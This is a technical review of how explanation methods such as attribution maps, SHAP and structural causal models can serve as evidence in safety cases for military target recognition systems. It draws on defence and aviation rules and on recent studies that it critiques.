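Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations matter much less to the people who deploy a system than to those who design it or investigate its faults. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and much of the AI in current military systems is simple enough to understand. For the opaque systems that remain, Wood says users need to predict when the system will work and when it won't, but don't need to know why. Soldiers already work with animals in combat roles without being able to fully explain their behaviour, and Wood thinks training people and machines as a team is similarly more valuable than explaining each decision. Explainability could even make things worse if commanders treat it as a checklist item and assume that an explainable system makes fewer mistakes.

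The user studies partly support this view. Maps helped most with finding faults, which is a developer's task, and the sonar operators got no measurable benefit. Maps can also give false assurance, since they can easily make people more likely to agree with wrong labels.

There are two good replies to Wood. First, *Black Box Warfare*, though not written as an answer to Wood, shows that explanations do affect people who deploy AI. If explanations can change a decision about a strike, their accuracy matters. Second, predictability depends on familiar conditions. An operator may know that a recogniser is right 95% of the time in open fields but have no such figure for a damaged town. An explanation map that highlights a wall instead of the vehicle could be a useful warning there, provided the map is faithful and the operator has time to read it.

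Medicine has a similar dispute over whether an approximate explanation can be useful at all. Hatherley and colleagues summarise the critics' case. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Others say that post-hoc explanations only rationalise a decision, and that explaining why a model gave an answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

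Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, yet people rely on them. Simplified models are useful throughout science though they are literally false. In one study they cite, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Doctors can also combine an explanation with other evidence, such as the system's error rates and known weaknesses, to justify a decision.

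This is a good answer to the claim that approximate explanations are useless, and the X-ray result supports it. But a simplified model in science is justified by making predictions that people can check. Attribution maps should meet the same standard, and many of the maps tested earlier predicted the network's behaviour poorly. Hatherley and colleagues call post-hoc explanations useful but no "silver bullet".

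*From transparency to trust* (2026), presented in July, outlines a doctoral project on these questions for object detection in defence. The project will begin with a systematic review, then develop an explanation method for detectors that combine infrared and colour images. A third study will examine what different groups in defence expect from explanations. A final experiment will test whether explanations support well-founded trust or encourage overreliance as the detector's reliability changes. That experiment would directly test the danger in the 100-image example, but the project has no results yet.

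## Which methods give a safety assessor the evidence needed?

For most claims in a safety case, the best evidence comes from changing the image or scene and recording what the recogniser does. Attribution maps are mainly useful for deciding what to change, and no attribution method provides enough evidence by itself. Some researchers argue that certain stages of safety work also need a causal model, but their fitted model missed several causes that a simple before-and-after comparison found.

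### From explanation to safety claim

A safety case divides the statement "this system is acceptably safe for this use" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An assumption links each piece of evidence to its claim, and when the evidence is an attribution map, that assumption is usually the weakest part.

Suppose a developer claims that a recogniser doesn't depend on the ground around a vehicle, and offers as evidence 500 explanation maps that place 90% of their importance on the vehicle. The maps support the claim only if they show what the network used. That is doubtful, because many methods assign high importance to the vehicle's bright pixels.

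The developer could instead replace the ground in 300 chips with measured ground from other sites. If no label changes, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such replacements would change a label, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. This assumes that the chips are independent, which chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are not, and that the cutting and pasting does not itself affect the network's output. The developer can check the second assumption by pasting in other ground from the same site as a control, but there is no such control for the 500 maps because nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

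An explanation can enter a safety case in several places, and each needs different supporting evidence.

| Use of the explanation | Claim | Supporting evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | "We tested every shortcut we suspected" | A test of each suspected cue | The search would have revealed the important shortcuts |
| Supporting a design claim | "The network does not rely on the ground" | Labels before and after replacing the ground | The new ground looks natural to the network |
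| Helping the operator | "Operators catch more wrong labels with maps" | A trial with wrong labels and placebo maps | Errors in the field resemble those in the trial |
| Investigating an incident | "The wall caused this wrong label" | A second run with the wall replaced | The edit changed nothing else that matters |

A certified explanation such as ViTaX's could support a narrower claim, about small pixel changes in one image.

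The safety case also has to name the explanation method and its settings, since another method could give a different map of the same decision.

### What do defence and aviation rules require?

British defence policy puts testing ahead of explanation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain a single decision in terms people can understand. It therefore treats testing as critical, because tests can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain an individual output.

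The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Project teams must test the AI across its operational design domain, the full set of conditions it is meant for, including realistic edge cases. They must also include its particular safety risks in the relevant safety cases. The directive recommends, but does not require, that models provide explanations and measures of uncertainty that suit each group of users.

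The UK Ministry of Defence also advises teams to validate synthetic data by examining how the AI processes it, because an AI can respond to different features than a person would. This matters for ATR because so much of its data is simulated. SAMPLE's synthetic and measured chips differ most in the background, so a developer who used similar chips as evidence would need to show that the network responds to both kinds in the same way.

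The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems other than generative AI, requires testers to study the user as well as the model. Testers evaluate interpretability, defined as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions. They also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside its expected performance range, and whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. This is close to usability as defined earlier. A convincing heat map would be weak evidence unless it helped users predict the system better.

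The manual also requires an independent test dataset that developers never see. An assessor could use it to test explanations too, since developers could not have picked an explanation method based on how good its maps looked on those images.

EASA, the European Union's civil aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover explainability, technical robustness and human oversight, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules.

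Military aircraft are outside EASA's authority. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus, tries out a draft civil standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on two hypothetical military products, one of them an infrared ATR system on a drone. Under its requirements, decoys must appear in 10% of the images in most of the datasets and 40% of those in the robustness test. Explanation methods have a small role in the process, as a way to look for biases while verifying the model.

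The example gives ATR level E, the lowest of aviation's five assurance levels, and describes the software as passing its results to a human operator who makes the decisions. The Airbus team still recommends the full process because the mission depends on the software. But the low rating depends on the operator's ability to catch wrong labels, and explanations have led some users to accept more of them. A safety case that relied on the operator would need evidence that the operator can catch these errors.

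de Cacqueray and colleagues also point out that military customers may keep operating details secret. A developer who doesn't know where the system will operate can't choose the right test images, and the same gap would weaken any test of the explanations.

Sheh and Monteath (2026) would demand more from explanations than the British directive does. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, written several years before its release, they argue that forensic and compliance work needs explanations drawn from the decision process itself. They advise "extreme caution" with techniques that can't readily provide such explanations, because checking those techniques depends partly on statistics.

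The British position is more practical, since post-hoc maps don't meet that standard and good tests can measure risk without them. But tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to include. On ATRNet-STAR, a developer who tested only familiar scenes would have missed the collapse in accuracy on new ones. A map that highlighted the ground could have given the developer a reason to test new scenes.

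### Nineteen criteria from driving safety

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) start from what safety standards require and then ask which explanation methods could provide it. They derived 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life from AMLAS (University of York guidance on machine-learning safety) and three international standards for road vehicles (ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800).

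To meet the four criteria for hazard identification, an explanation should contain a directed chain from an input condition to the dangerous behaviour, give the size of the effect, control for confounders (third factors that influence both the supposed cause and the effect) and list the conditions that trigger the hazard.

The team scored six classes of method, including SHAP and Grad-CAM, which are already familiar. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. Chain-of-causation traces are reasons that a driving model writes as it chooses an action. The other two, structural causal models and causal tracing, are the causal methods.

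A class of explanation methods satisfies a criterion if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, regardless of how well the methods have been implemented. For example, SHAP fails the first hazard criterion because its output is a ranked list of features, which doesn't show which causes lead to which effects. Each criterion is worth 2 points if satisfied, 1 if partly satisfied and 0 if failed, so the maximum score across the 19 criteria is 38.

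| Method class | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, the team then compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

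$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{2 \times \text{number of criteria}}$$

In hazard identification, the structural causal model meets all four criteria and scores 8, while the next-best method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%, and Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%.

| Stage | Criteria | Result |
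|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | Causal methods ahead by 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | Tie |
| Data management | 3 | Causal methods ahead by 50% |
| Model development | 1 | Chain-of-causation traces ahead |
| Verification | 2 | Tie |
| Monitoring in service | 3 | Tie |
| Incident investigation | 4 | Causal methods ahead by 50% |

SHAP is acceptable for safety requirements and verification on this scoring, and Grad-CAM only for verification.

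### What is a structural causal model?

A structural causal model has a variable for each relevant factor and an equation that sets its value from its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. Here is a small example for a SAR recogniser and a vehicle on flat ground:

$$L := \frac{h}{\tan\theta}, \qquad Y := f(L, C, U)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the radar shadow, $h$ is the vehicle's height and $\theta$ is the depression angle. $Y$ is the class score, $C$ is the brightness of the clutter and $U$ is everything else that affects the score. The sign $:=$ means that the right side determines the left. In the graph, arrows run from the angle to the shadow to the score, and a separate arrow runs from the clutter to the score.

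For a vehicle 2.5 metres high, the shadow is 9.3 metres long at 15° and 1.4 metres long at 60°. To predict what a steeper view would do, an analyst fixes the angle at 60° and recalculates everything that depends on it. Researchers write this intervention as $do(\theta = 60°)$. It usually gives a different answer from a comparison of existing images:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\theta=60^\circ)] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta=60^\circ]$$

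In Shaya's experiment with an incomplete reference library, only 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training chips at 60°. Comparing scores for the 15° and 60° training chips would mix the effect of the angle with differences between the vehicles. The intervention gives the average score we would see if the radar imaged all 40 types at 60°, which is what an assessor needs to know.

The arrows can come from physics, as in the shadow equation, or from data. Priyadershi and colleagues learned them from data with two standard algorithms, PC and GES. PC first connects every pair of variables, then removes a connection if a statistical test finds no relationship between the two after accounting for other variables. If the test is too weak to detect a real effect, PC removes a real causal connection.

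### Does the argument for causal models hold?

This kind of mistake probably happened in the team's own experiment, which used 1,996 clips of real driving and a model that turns camera images into a planned path and written reasons. The team made 39 disturbed versions of each clip, using seven types of disturbance at several strengths, and measured how far the planned path moved.

The fitted causal model connected only three disturbances to the change in path: extra brightness, darkness and noise. It missed fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. Loosening the statistical threshold added fog, but never the other three. A plain comparison of the clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues blame the statistical test, partly because the data columns for the three missing disturbances were at least 92% zeros.

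The scoring system can't detect such failures because the score is based only on the type of output. A graph with every arrow pointing the wrong way would still meet the criterion for a directed chain. The team acknowledges that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient.

The researchers also describe the plain comparison as correlational, but they added each disturbance to the same clips themselves, so it is a controlled experiment that measures what the disturbance caused. It should have its own row in the scoring. For hazard identification, a set of such experiments would measure the size of each effect and control for confounding. If it also partly satisfied the other two criteria, it would score 6 points out of 8, and the structural causal model's lead would be (8 − 6)/8 = 25%, below the 30% cut-off. The broader argument that an assessor needs evidence from interventions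 would still hold, but the scores would no longer support the claim that this evidence has to come from a causal graph.

The criteria depend on interpretation. Where a standard requires causal analysis, the team reads "causal" in Pearl's strict sense, and they accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. Changing any single score by one step would not alter any of their three verdicts. Two such changes would be enough to overturn the verdict on data management, by cutting the lead from 3 points out of 6 to 1 (17%). Two of the three criteria at that stage rest on the team's own reading of the standards.

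All the researchers work at NVIDIA and did the scoring themselves, though they plan to bring in outside raters. They ran only three of the six method classes. They could not run Grad-CAM, for example, because it was incompatible with the driving model, so they based its low score on reasoning about its output.

A method of the right type may still not help much in practice. In one failure, extra brightness moved the car's planned path by 32 metres as it slowly approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked the brightness only eighth among the possible causes, and the causal model's learned signal pointed to a later symptom instead of the cause. Across all the test cases, diagnosis from such signals was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% achievable by always guessing the most common cause. SHAP could still help an investigator decide what to test first, because it put the actual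 disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of comparable failures.

### From driving to target recognition

Starting from the rules and working back to the evidence transfers well to ATR, but the verdicts don't apply directly because their criteria come from road-vehicle standards. An ATR assessor would have to derive new criteria from the applicable defence rules. The British and American rules put more weight on testing and on what users can do.

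The chain of causes is also longer in ATR with an operator than in the driving experiment, where the harmful outcome was a bad path that researchers can measure by running the model. In ATR, unfamiliar ground might cause the recogniser to label a bus "air defence", the operator might confirm the label, and a strike might follow. Assessing the operator's step requires a trial with people, because running the recogniser tests only the labelling.

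The disturbances would change too. Brightness, fog and rain suit aerial photographs, but a radar test would vary the depression angle, speckle, interference and type of ground. Some of these conditions would be rare in any dataset, so an algorithm that learned a causal graph from the data might miss them, as it missed rain. Developers should measure the effect of each condition directly and use a graph to organise the results.

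Sheh and Monteath add that incident investigators need to know how the training data led to a mistake, because that may indicate where else the system will make it. An attribution map can't show this. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the map can show which pixels mattered, but not how the training data led to the error. Shaya's angle shortcut is a good radar example, since it came from a gap in the reference library rather than a region of any one image.

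*Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems* (Buhrmester, Muench and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanation methods for ATR specifically. The weaknesses it identifies in post-hoc methods include spurious explanations and instability under perturbations, according to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *AI explainability methods insufficient for safety-critical systems, study finds*. The review suggests that such methods may be insufficient for high-stakes use, and calls for approaches that are more robust, causally grounded and physically informed. The experiments on radar and other images described so far support this criticism, although an assessor can still use an unreliable map to decide what to test.

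### Why a single score can mislead

If an assessor compares methods by their average score, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for stability, 0.9 for robustness and 0.2 for causal validity, while method B scores 0.6 on all three. A averages 0.67 and B averages 0.60, so A ranks first even though its maps give little information about the network. If the assessor instead requires at least 0.5 on every criterion, only B passes.

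Giving causal validity more weight doesn't solve the problem, because method A stays ahead until that weight exceeds 43% of the total, and at that level a method with poor stability could be accepted instead. Minimum scores avoid this trade-off, but each one must be justified, for example by how often the safety case can tolerate a misleading map. Measurement error also matters, because a method that scores 0.52 on 50 chips could easily score below 0.5 on the next 50.

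Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) propose a single "Trust Score" in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. By default, the score is the plain average of robustness and fidelity. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when they add noise to the input. Fidelity is meant to show whether the features an explanation ranks highest affect the prediction. They tested the score on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 83 features each, using SHAP and LIME to explain several models.

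The fidelity formula appears to be the wrong way round:

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction and $f(x_{\setminus k})$ is the prediction after replacing the $k$ highest-ranked features with their averages. If the replacement doesn't change the prediction, the formula gives a perfect score of 1, although the paper describes a score near 1 as a sign that the features matter. The table shows three of the published results and how they change if $1 - F$ replaces $F$.

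| Model and method | Robustness | Fidelity as published | Trust Score | Fidelity reversed | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, received a Trust Score of 0.80 with SHAP even though some of its explanations were all zeros and so contained no information. To avoid dividing by zero, the team added the same tiny number to every feature, which makes any two empty explanations identical and gives them perfect robustness. Correcting the fidelity formula makes the problem worse, because this combination then has the highest score of the twelve the team tested.

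Requiring at least 0.5 on each measurement wouldn't have caught the problem with the published formula, since all three combinations in the table pass. With the formula reversed, all three fail on fidelity. Minimum scores therefore help only when each score measures what it is meant to measure. Ralinirina and colleagues do advise caution with the score when a model is overfitted, and warn that a single number loses detail.

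### The methods compared

The table below keeps the four criteria separate. The average ranks for stability, where lower is better, come from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which compared 17 attribution methods. The benchmark calls this property robustness, which overlaps with stability as defined here. A method's rank can vary widely across the six measures being averaged. LIME, for example, was at or near the bottom on five of them and fourth on the other.

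Usability has the least evidence. Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test explainability with people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). Moshkovitz and colleagues found a larger share in their survey of conference papers, so the figure depends on which papers one counts. Because there is so little testing with people, most entries in the last column describe practical strengths and weaknesses rather than measured effects on decisions.

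| Method family | Causal validity | Stability | Robustness | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and integrated gradients | Weak for plain gradients on SAMPLE; integrated gradients with a black baseline largely misses shadows | Same map on every run; average rank 5.5 for plain gradients | Integrated gradients did comparatively well under random changes to digit images | Often scattered and hard to read |
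| Grad-CAM and its variants | Coarse; can miss small parts | Faint noise changed many maps of skin images; average rank 6.5 for Grad-CAM | Fairly good under ordinary corruption of skin images, poor under manipulation | Easy to read, so a wrong map can be convincing |
| Occlusion, RISE and D-RISE | Measure real changes in the score, but depend on the replacement; occlusion misses redundant evidence | RISE and D-RISE vary between runs unless they use many masks | Little evidence for radar | D-RISE took over a minute per image |
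| LIME and KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP was noisy on SAMPLE and mixed vehicle with ground | Vary between runs; average rank 14.5 for both | Little evidence for radar | People using LIME still did worse under time pressure |
| Attention rollout | Same map for every class, so it cannot explain a choice between two labels | Same map on every run | Little evidence for radar | Could mislead an operator comparing two labels |
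| Recognisers built from physical components | Exact final sum, but the meaning of the components needs testing | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Structural causal models | Can represent causes, but the fitted driving model missed at least three of seven | Six links appeared in all ten splits of the driving data | Not established | Not established |
| Controlled changes to a region or condition | Strongest, if the change is realistic | Same result when repeated on the same image and network | Can include degraded images and new scenes | Suit developers and investigators; untested with operators |
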